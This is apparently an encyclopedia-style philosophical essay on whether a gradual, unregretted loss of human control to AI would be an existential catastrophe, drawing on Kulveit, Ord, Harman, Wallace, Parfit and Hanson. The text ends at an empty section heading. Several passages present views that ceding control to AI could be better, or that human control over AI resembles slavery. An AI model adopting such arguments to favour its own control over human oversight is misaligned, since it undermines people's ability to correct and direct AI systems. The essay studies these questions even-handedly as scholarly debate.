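# Would a loss of human control that nobody regrets be a catastrophe? The charges of paternalism and status quo bias

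## What is the claim that an unregretted loss of control would be a catastrophe?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its institutions to artificial intelligence (AI) a little at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the idea. Earlier accounts of AI risk had mostly described a sudden takeover by a system that outwits everybody. In the gradual version, each AI system may do exactly what its operator asks, but people still lose control because they keep handing over the work and decisions that gave them influence over the economy, culture and the state.

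Some writers on AI risk hold that a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe even if it were unregretted, meaning that nobody living after it wished it undone. Critics find this presumptuous and ask who is entitled to call a world a catastrophe if the people living in it are content.

### Disempowerment, relative and absolute

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why today's institutions serve people tolerably well. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and labour receives around 60% of it, so an economy that ignored people would have neither customers nor workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas have needed people to hold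 and spread them, so an idea that ruined those people tended to disappear with them.

AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would remove this dependence. A company that insisted on human oversight would fall behind competitors that did not, and states would face the same pressure from their rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to today. These changes would also reinforce each other, since companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

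At the end of this process people are disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs in a nominally rich world, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Few would dispute that this is terrible. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich, living on capital income or state payments, but their share of the decisions shrinks towards nothing. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The economy grows, and eventually nearly all of its activity may serve AI operations unrelated to any human purpose.

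The disputed claim is about the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues write that this "would represent an enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life did not fall below current levels, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends it chose.

They are less severe about culture. A world in which AI systems produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship is, in their words, "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would lose the means to keep harmful ideologies and addictive content in check. They therefore treat losing the ability to steer the economy as bad in itself, and losing the ability to steer culture as bad because it removes a safeguard against later harm. If people are prosperous and happy for centuries, the feared cultural harm has apparently not arrived, but the complaint about steering the economy is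 unaffected.

Some people who take the prospect of losing control seriously do not think it would be bad. A reader replying to the forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objected that the word "disempowerment" covers two different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and are treated decently, which the reader considered acceptable. In the other, AI systems keep humans poor and oppressed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that AI sharing their aims might decide better, and that refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake.

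In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that really does act in humanity's best interests, but he still calls the result an existential threat. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot manage their own affairs, extended to the whole species. He argues that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. His main support is a comparison with American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy, which rightly convinces nobody now. But Krook answers that claim largely by denying that the happiness was real, which leaves open the harder case in which the contentment is genuine.

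Whether any of this will happen is a separate dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticises the mechanisms on which gradual scenarios rely. A person who thinks the process improbable can still ask how bad its result would be.

### Existential catastrophe as lost potential

Kulveit and colleagues take their idea of lost potential from the philosopher Toby Ord. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside earlier ones by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extinction is the obvious example, but the definition also covers futures in which humans survive but nearly everything worthwhile they might have achieved is out of reach. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but he requires that most of the potential be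 gone and that very little remain.

Ord therefore compares a future with what could have been, so a future can fall short without being worse than the present. If humanity's prospects are far better than its current condition, then staying in that condition forever would count as a catastrophe. Ord concedes that this sounds odd and compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the decision may have ruined the rest of its life.

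Ord's definition does not require anybody to suffer or complain, so people's contentment with a loss of control does not rule out a catastrophe. But the loss of *human* control is not enough by itself to make one, which complicates the case for those who fear disempowerment. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) makes the same point about AI. From an impartial standpoint, AI replacing humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Greaves uses a demanding benchmark, under which an event qualifies only if it is about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse.

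A rich and happy world could be almost as great a loss as extinction if humanity could have had a far better future. Suppose, for illustration, that the best future open to humanity is worth 100, early extinction is worth 0, and a contented future under AI control is worth 5. Entering that contented future forfeits 95 points, nearly as many as extinction would. If the same future is worth 60, the loss is 40 points, which is large but leaves most of the potential intact. People's lives may be identical in the two calculations, which differ only in their estimate of how much better things could have gone. That estimate depends heavily on one's moral theory. The entry on dystopias on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example. If everyone lived forever as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, a classical utilitarian might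 still have to call the result a dystopia, because worlds built for positive experience could have contained so much more of it.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilization that survives in a permanently terrible form. He sorts these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

An undesired dystopia is a world that nobody wants but that persists because no individual can safely leave it. In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, retold on the EA Forum, everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. In an enforced dystopia, some people want that world and impose it on the rest, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most inhabitants of a desired dystopia support it. Ord's examples are a world that never recognises some serious injustice and so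 perpetuates it, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world whose people replaced themselves with something far less valuable without realising it, such as machines that feel nothing.

If an unregretted loss of control is a catastrophe, it belongs among the desired dystopias. Calling it a dystopia doesn't show that it is a catastrophe, because the word already implies that most of the value is missing. Ord's examples are also easier to condemn than the disputed case, because none of them involves people who see their situation clearly, feel happy in it and approve of it. Unfeeling machines have no contentment that could count against condemning their world. People who overlook an injustice, or who replace themselves by mistake, have made an error. The believers in a locked-in religion probably cannot imagine any other life.

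### Four reasons why people may not regret a loss

People may therefore feel no regret for quite different reasons. One is that they may not know they have lost anything. If elections continue and the ministers are still human, citizens may believe that they govern themselves.

Or they may know the bare fact but be unable to imagine the alternative. Schoolchildren might learn that humans once wrote their own laws, as children now learn about feudal dues, with no sense of what taking part was like. Ord's uneducated child may grow up this way.

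Someone can also fully understand what was lost and still not wish the loss undone, because they are attached to what came afterwards. Their friendships, their work and perhaps their own existence depend on history having gone as it did. They might even agree that the handover was a mistake.

Finally, people may approve with full information. They know what control was, can imagine having it, set aside their fondness for the familiar and judge the new arrangement better. The critics' argument depends most on this case, and it is also the case where it is hardest to say what the inhabitants have missed if someone else calls the outcome a catastrophe.

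### A contented country in three variants

In a hypothetical country, AI systems decide the laws, the budget and what the schools teach. The country stands for all of humanity, so nobody can move to a place with different arrangements or compare their own with another country's. Incomes are high and services work. Almost everyone says they are content and do not wish to go back. Three versions of the country differ in how it came to be governed this way and whether it can change back.

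In variant A, the citizens handed over control by referendum, after a long debate and with accurate information about what to expect. Any later majority can take control back, and enough people keep the necessary skills to make this a real possibility. It is doubtful whether these people count as disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat disempowerment as an existential outcome only when people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation that people can revise does not qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion, because it treats control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. Citizens who can dismiss their machine government still have that capacity, even if they never use it.

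In variant B the vote was the same and the information was just as good, but nobody can undo the result. How difficult a return must be before it counts as impossible is a matter of degree. The founding generation consented to an arrangement that their grandchildren did not consent to and cannot get out of. Both of Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions hold, though they add that calling such an outcome existential also requires a value judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

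In variant C there was no vote. Ministries, companies and households handed decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until elections no longer changed anything important. The systems that gained from this also supplied much of the news, teaching and companionship that shaped what people now want. People can't take back control, partly because hardly anyone wants to. This variant is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

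A and B differ only in whether the change can be reversed, so anyone who accepts A but condemns B must be objecting to permanence. C differs from B in two ways, the missing vote and the influence on people's wishes, and an objection to C may rest on either. Fully informed approval is most plausible in A. It is hard to establish in C, because the systems whose rule people approve of also chose much of what those people know.

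### The four charges

Critics can bring four charges against anyone who calls such a country a catastrophe, or who would act now to prevent it:

- The charge of imposed values is that the verdict measures later people's lives by the standards of people alive today, although later people have standards of their own and perhaps an equally good claim to be right.
- The charge of paternalism is that preserving human control for the benefit of people who would be happy without it means interfering in their lives, without their consent, for their own good.
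- The charge of taking a choice away is that whoever blocks the handover removes an option that future people might prefer, namely to let AI systems govern and to spend their own lives on something else.
- The charge of status quo bias is that human control seems precious mainly because it is what people have now, and that a population raised under AI government would feel the same about its own arrangements.

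## Does the absence of regret show that nothing bad happened?

All four charges draw on the premise that a loss nobody minds is not a loss. This is natural to believe, because people who live under an arrangement usually know it better than outsiders do, and in everyday life, being pleased with a decision afterwards is a fair sign that it was a good one. If a whole population looks back on the end of human control and would not change it, anyone who still calls it a catastrophe should be able to explain what was bad about it.

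### When later gladness is evidence

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks what a person can learn about a choice from predicting that she will be glad of it. In Harman's sense, someone is glad of an event if, all things considered, she prefers it to what would have happened otherwise. Being glad requires more than having no regrets, because people who never think about an event don't regret it. So if gladness is weak evidence that a choice was right, a lack of regret is even weaker evidence.

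The reasoning works in Harman's first case. She is deciding between working on a paper and going to the cinema, predicts that tomorrow she will be glad she worked, and concludes that she should work. The same reasoning seems to go wrong in her other cases. The parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant, which would let him grow up hearing. They know deaf adults whose character and friendships grew out of their deafness and who don't wish they had been cured as babies. The parents can predict that if they refused the implant, they would love the deaf man their son became and be glad of their choice. A 14-year-old girl thinking of having a child can likewise predict that she will love it and never wish it away. Harman thinks that the parents should still choose the implant and that the girl should wait.

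Harman considers only later gladness that is reasonable and well informed. She sets aside cases where the gladness proves nothing, such as when a drug makes someone delighted with terrible choices or an expedition turns up misleading evidence of its own success. The young mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers that this child exists, and Harman finds nothing unreasonable in that.

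The reasoning depends on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that the preference will be reasonable, and that she will be at least as well placed to judge as she is now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a better-informed future self is a kind of expert on it. But reasonable preferences also depend on whom a person loves, which changes over time. Before the girl conceives, there is no child for her to love, so the reason that will later support her preference doesn't yet exist.

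If the girl waited, she would have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and she would then be glad that she had not conceived at 14. The same reasoning therefore supports both choices. Harman also denies that the girl can't go wrong, because one of the two lives would go much better and an ordinary 14-year-old can see which.

Comparing how glad people would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better. Harman imagines Mary, who is just managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she had the fifth child, she couldn't bear the thought of that child not existing. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent. She would be gladder after the worse choice, because loving a child involves stronger feelings than being prudent does.

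Working on the paper is different because the benefit of the work explains both why Harman should do it and why she will be glad she did. In such a case, gladness is a good sign that the choice was right. It is not a good sign when it comes from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Both are likely in the contented country of the previous section, where AI systems make the laws. Its citizens love people they met because history went as it did, and they could not identify with the people they would have become in a self-governing country.

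None of this shows that the loss of control was bad. In each of Harman's cases, the judgment that the choice was a mistake rests on separate grounds, such as the ordinary view that a 14-year-old is too young to raise a child. Her argument shows that contentment doesn't prove that nothing bad happened, but anyone who condemns the contented country's loss of control still needs an independent reason why human control matters. Such reasons can be disputed. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doubts that a deaf life is worse than a hearing one, although she agrees that the parents reason badly.

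Howard studies choices that people make on behalf of others, which more closely resemble a generation's choice to hand over control on behalf of its grandchildren. She retells a supposedly true story about an old clown of the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, as a clown should. He blessed his father as he told the story, but his approval plainly does not excuse what his father did.

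She proposes comparing the attitudes that would follow from every available choice. If someone would be glad to have done a thing and would regret not having done it, the two predictions together support doing it. She thinks the case of the paper works only because readers assume that an evening at the cinema would have ended in regret. If the child would reasonably be glad either way, as she thinks the deaf baby would be, future attitudes give no reason to prefer either choice. One option may still be much better than the other, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

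### How attachment prevents regret

Harman argues that people may reasonably be glad of a mistake. R. Jay Wallace goes further and argues that they can become unable to regret one. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) summarises his 2013 book of that name. On his account, full regret is a preference that the past had gone differently, strong enough that one would change it if one could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, so nobody can hold both towards the same event at once. Wallace thinks that loving a person, or being devoted to the work that gives one's life meaning, commits one to affirming whatever had to happen for that person or work to exist. He calls this the affirmation dynamic.

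Suppose a woman in the contented country met her husband in a job that exists only because AI systems run the ministries. On Wallace's account, her love for him commits her to affirming the handover, whatever she thinks of it politically. But this doesn't make the handover any more justified, just as Wallace holds that the young mother's inability to regret conceiving does not justify her decision after the fact. Reviewing Wallace's book *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel illustrates the same point with a friend who breaks a promise to drive someone to the airport. The flight crashes, killing everyone on board. The would-be passenger can't regret missing it, but the friend should still have kept the promise.

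People can therefore be glad of their own history and, without contradiction, warn others against it. Wallace makes this point about deaf parents, who may affirm their own deafness while choosing for their children to hear. Similarly, contented citizens might not wish their own past undone and yet advise a second country that is still deciding to keep human control. Their advice would be better evidence of whether the loss of control was bad than their lack of regret is, because none of their marriages or careers depends on what the second country decides.

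Wallace applies the dynamic even to events long before a person's birth. Many people exist because a pointless war drove an ancestor into a refugee camp, where she met her future husband. If Wallace is right, their love of their own families commits them to affirming the war. This is awkward for the premise behind the four charges, that an event nobody can regret was not bad. On that premise, a war would cease to have been bad once its victims had died and everyone alive owed their existence to it.

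Nagel thinks this extravagant. He proposes something like a statute of limitations, under which people may take distant history as given and reserve affirmation and regret for what came later. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The View from Here* also objects that the affirmation dynamic gets surprisingly little defence, considering how much depends on it. If these reviewers are right, critics of the catastrophe verdict have a somewhat stronger case. Citizens born long after the handover could then regret it without disowning their marriages, and if they still didn't regret it, that would be better evidence that they had lost nothing important. But they might simply have forgotten it, so one would have to ask them.

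Wallace also allows for cases in which people should feel torn. His example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's imaginary Gauguin, who deserts his family to paint in Tahiti and succeeds. Gauguin can't simply affirm his choice, because the people he wronged are still alive and have a claim against him. The young mother's case differs because the person with the best claim against her is her daughter, who is glad to be alive. In variant C of the contented country, where control slipped away without a vote, the first generation could complain as Gauguin's family does. Once they had died, nobody living would have that claim, although the original event would be the same.

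### Worse for nobody

Even if later people's feelings prove little, the critic can make the stronger argument that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and that it's hard to find anyone for whom this one is bad. Derek Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984) shows why this is a serious difficulty and why many philosophers don't accept the conclusion.

Parfit points out that if a person's parents had not conceived him within about a month of when they did, he would never have existed, because a different sperm and egg would have met. Any large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children. The effect spreads with each generation, until after a century or two nobody alive would have existed without the change. Parfit asks how many people today could claim that they would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

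He then imagines a community choosing whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it chooses Depletion, life will be slightly better than under Conservation for two centuries, then much worse for many centuries. The later people still have lives worth living, and they would not have existed under Conservation, because other people would have been born instead. So none of them can say that Depletion made them worse off, which is known as the non-identity problem.

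A handover of government to AI systems would disturb people's lives at least as much as an energy policy would. After two centuries, every citizen of the contented country would owe their existence to the handover, and if their lives were worth living, none could claim that it had made them worse off. We would therefore expect them not to complain, whether the handover was good or disastrous.

Most philosophers who consider Depletion still think it the worse choice. Parfit explains this by arguing that outcomes can differ in value even if no individual does better in one than in the other. He suggests that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the worse one is the one whose people are worse off, whoever they are. He adds that even if he were the 14-year-old's child, he could agree, without regretting his own birth, that it would have been better if his mother had waited and had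 a different child.

*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the replies of those who hold that what is bad must be bad for someone. David Heyd denies that existing can be compared with never existing, so a choice that creates a person can't be worse for that person or wrong them. David Boonin accepts that Depletion is not wrong and tries to explain why it seems wrong. When people are badly off, some choice has usually made them worse off, and he thinks we mistakenly assume the same in the rare cases where it isn't true. The entry replies that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still think Depletion wrong. The view that what is bad must be bad for someone also has troubling implications. In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple takes $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. If the child's life is worth living and it would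 not otherwise have existed, the couple has done nothing bad *to the child*, which on this view leaves little to object to.

These replies don't apply to people who were already alive. The first generation in variant C could have kept its say in public affairs, so on any view it may have lost something. But a loss confined to one generation is much smaller than the destruction of most of humanity's potential. Anyone who calls the contented country an existential catastrophe must therefore hold that a future can be worse without being worse for the people in it.

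Parfit's principle for comparing outcomes applies only if the number of people is the same, and nobody knows whether a world under AI government would contain as many people as one under human government. The simplest principle for unequal numbers ranks populations by their total well-being. It implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The judgement that Depletion is worse looks secure enough without a general theory, but judging the whole human future requires comparing populations of different sizes.

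### Two populations compared

Suppose humanity has two possible futures. In one, people keep control of their institutions, and in the other, they lose it permanently. Two centuries later, each population learns about both histories and says which it prefers.

| | Judging the future with human control | Judging the future without it |
|---|---|---|
| **People who kept control** | Prefer it | Would not want it |
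| **People who lost control** | Would not want it | Prefer it |

If the test of a future is whether its own inhabitants prefer it, both futures pass. Approval alone can't rank them, because if a future were better whenever somebody preferred it to the alternative, each would be better than the other, which is impossible. Tommy's case has the same structure, with one mother in place of whole populations. The same result follows from Wallace's account, if the dynamic reaches back that far, since each population is attached to people who exist only because of its own history.

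If we broke the tie by counting people, the larger population would win, and a government could improve its standing by increasing the birth rate. The case of Mary's fifth child is an objection to measuring how strongly each group feels. Howard gives another reason to reject comparisons of strength, which is that the choice itself changes the values by which people later judge it. A population educated to admire independence would use a different standard from one educated to admire good management.

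The critic can't infer from the contentment in the table's bottom row that the loss was harmless. Nor can those who fear disempowerment infer from the top row, which includes people alive today, that it was terrible.

People's preferences would be evidence if those who had lost control and those who had kept it agreed. If both groups preferred human control, that would favour keeping it, and if both preferred AI government, that would favour the handover. But if each group preferred its own situation, their preferences would not show which future is better, and attachment makes that result likely in either case.

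### What each theory of well-being implies

The ranking has to rest on something other than approval, and an obvious candidate is how well people's lives go. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of what makes a life go well into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. These have different implications for the contented country.

Hedonists hold that a life is good for the person living it to the extent that it contains pleasure and little pain. On this theory control has no value of its own, so happy people who lack it are not worse off for that reason alone. Losing control can still be a catastrophe if keeping it would have made people far happier, or led to far more happy people. But if AI systems turn out to be much better than parliaments at making people happy, a hedonist should regard the refusal to hand over control as the greater loss.

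Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well if the person actually gets what they want, and believing they have it isn't enough. The citizens who think they still govern themselves because elections continue have therefore lost something if they want self-government, even though they regret nothing. So the theory doesn't support the premise that a loss nobody notices is no loss. If the citizens know the truth and don't care about governing themselves, they have lost nothing by this standard, and the verdict again depends on whether much more satisfaction was attainable.

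This theory also gives the critic an answer to Harman. Harman treats later gladness as evidence of what one ought to do, but she notes that on a desire-satisfaction view, the future satisfaction of one's desires is part of what makes the choice right. However, satisfied desires are easy to produce. Parfit imagines someone offering to addict you to a harmless drug and supply it free for life. Every morning you would wake with a strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. If we add up satisfied desires, your life has improved, but few people would accept the offer. Parfit therefore considers a version that counts only a person's preferences about their life as a whole. On that version, whether citizens would choose a whole life under AI government matters much more than the daily satisfaction of small wants.

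Objective-list theorists hold that some things, commonly including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. If self-government is on the list, the contented citizens lack something good despite their approval. This theory most directly supports calling the loss of control a catastrophe, and Kulveit and colleagues need something like it when they call relative disempowerment an enormous loss even for people who remain rich.

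Even if self-government is on the list, losing it may not be an existential catastrophe. If it made up a tenth of what is good in a life and AI government provided the rest in abundance, the loss would be real but far too small to count as one. The defender of the verdict has to argue either that self-government carries great weight or that achievement and understanding would decline along with it. One voter among a hundred million has almost no influence on the law today, and it would be odd if most of the value of her life came from that influence. The stronger claim is that it is better for humanity as a whole to direct its own history, beyond any benefit to individual people. Some philosophers rank outcomes by ideals as well as by the sum of well-being. Larry Temkin, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, counts fairness and human flourishing among these ideals.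 Collective self-government could be another, but the defender would have to argue for including it.

The verdict that an unregretted loss of control is a catastrophe fails on hedonist and desire-satisfaction theories if keeping control would have produced little more happiness or satisfaction. It fails on an objective-list theory if self-government is missing from the list or counts for little. On all three theories, it also fails for anyone who agrees with Heyd or Boonin that a future can't be bad unless it is worse for somebody, though whatever the first generation lost would still count.

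### The critic's best case

So far the critic has relied on the contentment of people who grew up after the change. The critic has much better evidence in variant A, where the citizens voted for AI government after a long debate and can vote it out again.

These citizens approved of the handover *before* it happened, so they could not have been moved by love for people they had yet to meet or by attachment to careers that did not yet exist. They had accurate information, and they knew what they were giving up because they had been living under human control. None of Harman's reasons for discounting gladness applies to their vote. The top row of the table has changed as well, since people who had control preferred to give it up and, after living without it, still prefer not to have it. On Howard's test this counts in favour of the handover. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for the founding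 generation either, since the same people lived under both arrangements and can compare them.

An objective-list theorist can still insist that people who have experienced self-government and thought carefully about it have misjudged its value in their own lives. Many philosophers would deny that such a mistake is possible. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes a long-running dispute between those who think that only a person's desires give them reasons to act and those who think that facts about value do. On the first view, a fully informed citizen who doesn't want to govern isn't making a mistake. On the second, she could be, though her considered judgement would still be among the best available evidence of what self-government is worth.

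Someone who considers the loss of control a catastrophe can accept nearly all of this, because a handover that people can reverse is hardly disempowerment. The harder case is variant B, where the same informed citizens cast the same vote but nobody can undo it. The vote is just as good evidence as in variant A that AI government suited the people who voted for it. It is weaker evidence that AI government will suit their grandchildren, who will never have compared the two arrangements and whose contentment will be of the kind that Harman and Wallace gave us reason to discount.

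## Does the judgment impose present values on future people?

Calling an unregretted loss of control a catastrophe requires a standard. People's approval of their own situation can't rank the two futures, so the standard will usually be one that people hold today, and later generations may not share it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that much of the fear of AI is a fear of this difference in values, and that our descendants would have had alien values even without AI.

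### Would human values have drifted anyway?

Hanson first claims that humans are culturally plastic. Anthropologists have described societies with very different values, and a child who grows up in any of them acquires the local ones. Hanson adds that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that this change is about to accelerate. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases conversations in which Hanson defends these premises against the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Hanson estimates that 20,000 years ago the economy took about 250,000 years to double. A few centuries ago it took about 1,000 years, and now it takes about 15. He expects the rate of change to rise more than fiftyfold within a century. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as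 a thousand years would now.

If that is right, losing control is less bad than it seems. In the earlier illustration, the best human future is worth 100 and a contented future under AI control is worth 5. If humans who stayed in control would have drifted towards values that made their future worth only 10 by our standards, the handover loses five points rather than 95. A defender of the catastrophe verdict can reply that Ord's definition concerns what humanity *could* achieve, but losing that potential matters much less if drift would almost certainly have wasted it.

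Much therefore depends on how far human values can drift. Grace suggested that people's means change while their core aims, such as experiencing happiness, stay the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because something about biological humans keeps their values within a range he can accept. An AI might have no such limits. Hanson expects AI to inherit our values anyway, because companies will find that such products sell. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson argues too little for this, since a system trained to fit into the human economy need not care about what humans care about.

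Hanson also asked Grace what she wanted to preserve. People who like a particular song may not mind if it disappears, so long as hip hop survives. They may not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or even losing music if people enjoy something similarly complex and expressive. He could find no principle for where to stop. Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. Self-government raises the same difficulty. A person might be attached to parliaments, to elections of any kind, or to people having a say. But if they care only that somebody wise directs history, the contented country has lost nothing they value.

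### Has any generation chosen its future?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the EA Forum, doubts that humanity has ever controlled its future. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states, slavery, epidemics and stricter hierarchies should follow, and nobody chose the modern world either. He argues that as long as competition is strong or customs drift at random, no generation really gets to choose the future.

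He suggests three clearer versions of the worry. Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future, though he notes that this is a loss only if people would have chosen something better than what happened by default.

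Nobody in the contented country is dissatisfied, but the other two worries remain. One of them, that individuals have little influence, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by disempowerment, and comparison with the past is less reassuring on this point. In Garfinkel's analogy, the inhabitants of the world in the film *The Matrix* may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives. A forager couldn't stop the spread of farming, but she could argue with her band about where to camp. In variant C, where control slipped away without a vote, citizens have no comparable say in anything their institutions decide.

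One reader replied to Garfinkel that misaligned AI might destroy humanity's *potential* to control its future, which humanity could have even if it had never used it. Another thought that AI would take control in any case, so shaping the transition may be the first and last chance to choose. These replies give "losing control of our future" a clear meaning. They also make the catastrophe depend on an ability that no generation has yet shown, which makes it harder to be confident about how much was lost.

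### Does past change support letting go?

Hanson thinks that most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that led to our world, had they understood what was coming. In his view, the public rejected nuclear energy in roughly this way, after forming an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future. So if change has been good on the whole, that is partly because our ancestors did not foresee it. People who can now imagine a future full of AI may prevent it, and may then prevent later changes too.

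Dismissing this objection would be reckless, since we are glad that no earlier generation fixed its values permanently. But the people who call past changes in values progress were themselves formed by those changes. As Carlsmith points out, nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them didn't aim at different values. If we carelessly set in motion a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. The same problem arose with the two populations in the previous section, each of which preferred its own history.

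Carlsmith would rather ask whether the ancient Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they did not make our values more Greek. Mowshowitz expects that most people from the past would endorse most of our values. He thinks an average Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock, welcome our longer lives and better houses, and come to accept the end of slavery. Much ancient worship was a practical bargain, so a person who prayed to Apollo for results might stop once there was no need. Hanson thinks they would mind much more, because we neglect their gods and family lineages, talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, and put romance before duty to family. He doubts that people who cared about such duties saw them only as means to prosperity.

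Nobody can ask our ancestors what they would think of the present, but Hanson helpfully suggests separating increases in power from changes in values. Our ancestors would surely have welcomed the medicine that keeps children alive. That part of the track record is strong, but it doesn't bear on this dispute, because a future under human control could have good medicine too. The critic needs to show that changes in *values* have usually been improvements, which isn't clearly true even by our own standards. The shift to farming led to societies in which slavery was common, and for thousands of years most free people took it for granted. A Roman slaveholder could have compared his values with those of his foraging ancestors and concluded that values had improved.

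### What later people might see that we don't

However, the critic's argument can succeed even if moral views have not always improved. Nearly every past society held some moral belief that now seems terrible, and ours is very unlikely to be the first exception. Later people will know our arguments and a great deal that we don't, so if they think human control was overrated, we should take that seriously.

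How seriously we should take the contented citizens' view depends on their reasons for it. Abolition is the most persuasive example of moral progress because Aristotle could have understood the reasons for it, and enslaved people could have told him some of them. The citizens might also have reasons that we could understand. Suppose they had discovered that AI systems have feelings and interests, and had concluded that human control over them was a form of slavery that we were too comfortable to notice. Hanson's post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* uses similar language when it describes laws that require aligned AI as "slaving AI to human culture". If the citizens could show that they were right, it would be no defence that we hadn't thought of it.

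But Hanson does not believe that values usually change for good reasons. He told Mowshowitz that argument is a relatively weak force, and that people mostly go along with the world around them as it changes. The more this explains later generations' values, the less evidence their disagreement with us provides about who is right. So Hanson can't easily combine his account of drift with the hope that our successors will judge better than we do.

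Hanson's 2026 post *Mistaking Context for Virtue* opens with a thought experiment that helps separate the two explanations. He imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options, and teaching them new facts. If they adopted our values as soon as they learned the facts, that would suggest we understand something they didn't. If they changed only after years of living with our wealth, comfort would be a likelier explanation, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that our values are better.

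### If values drift, is there more reason to intervene?

Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, the most extreme version of Hanson's premise, in which future humans without AI would end up with values that we would find worthless even after full reflection. He argues that if you care about the future having value, this gives you a reason to exert *more* control over it. Hanson seems to be saying both that our descendants' values would horrify us on reflection and that we should let those values develop, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

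He thinks we would want to leave room for moral progress of a kind we would endorse, so he does not mean that we should lock in today's opinions. Influencing future values also doesn't have to involve tampering with anybody's mind. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it towards another button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. This answers the charge that we would be forcing our values on people who have others. It also weakens one complaint about AI, because citizens born long after a handover had no earlier values for the AI systems to overwrite.

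Despite his conclusion, Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control the values of future humans, and asks who we are to divert the boulder. He thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel uneasy too. They have good reason to, because anybody can use his argument. A religious fundamentalist who thinks that most of our descendants will be damned has, from his own point of view, an overwhelming reason to control what they believe. Carlsmith's reply shows that it makes sense to act on one's values when the future is at stake, but whether others should accept the result depends on what those values are and on how one acts.

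### Lewis and the power of one generation over the next

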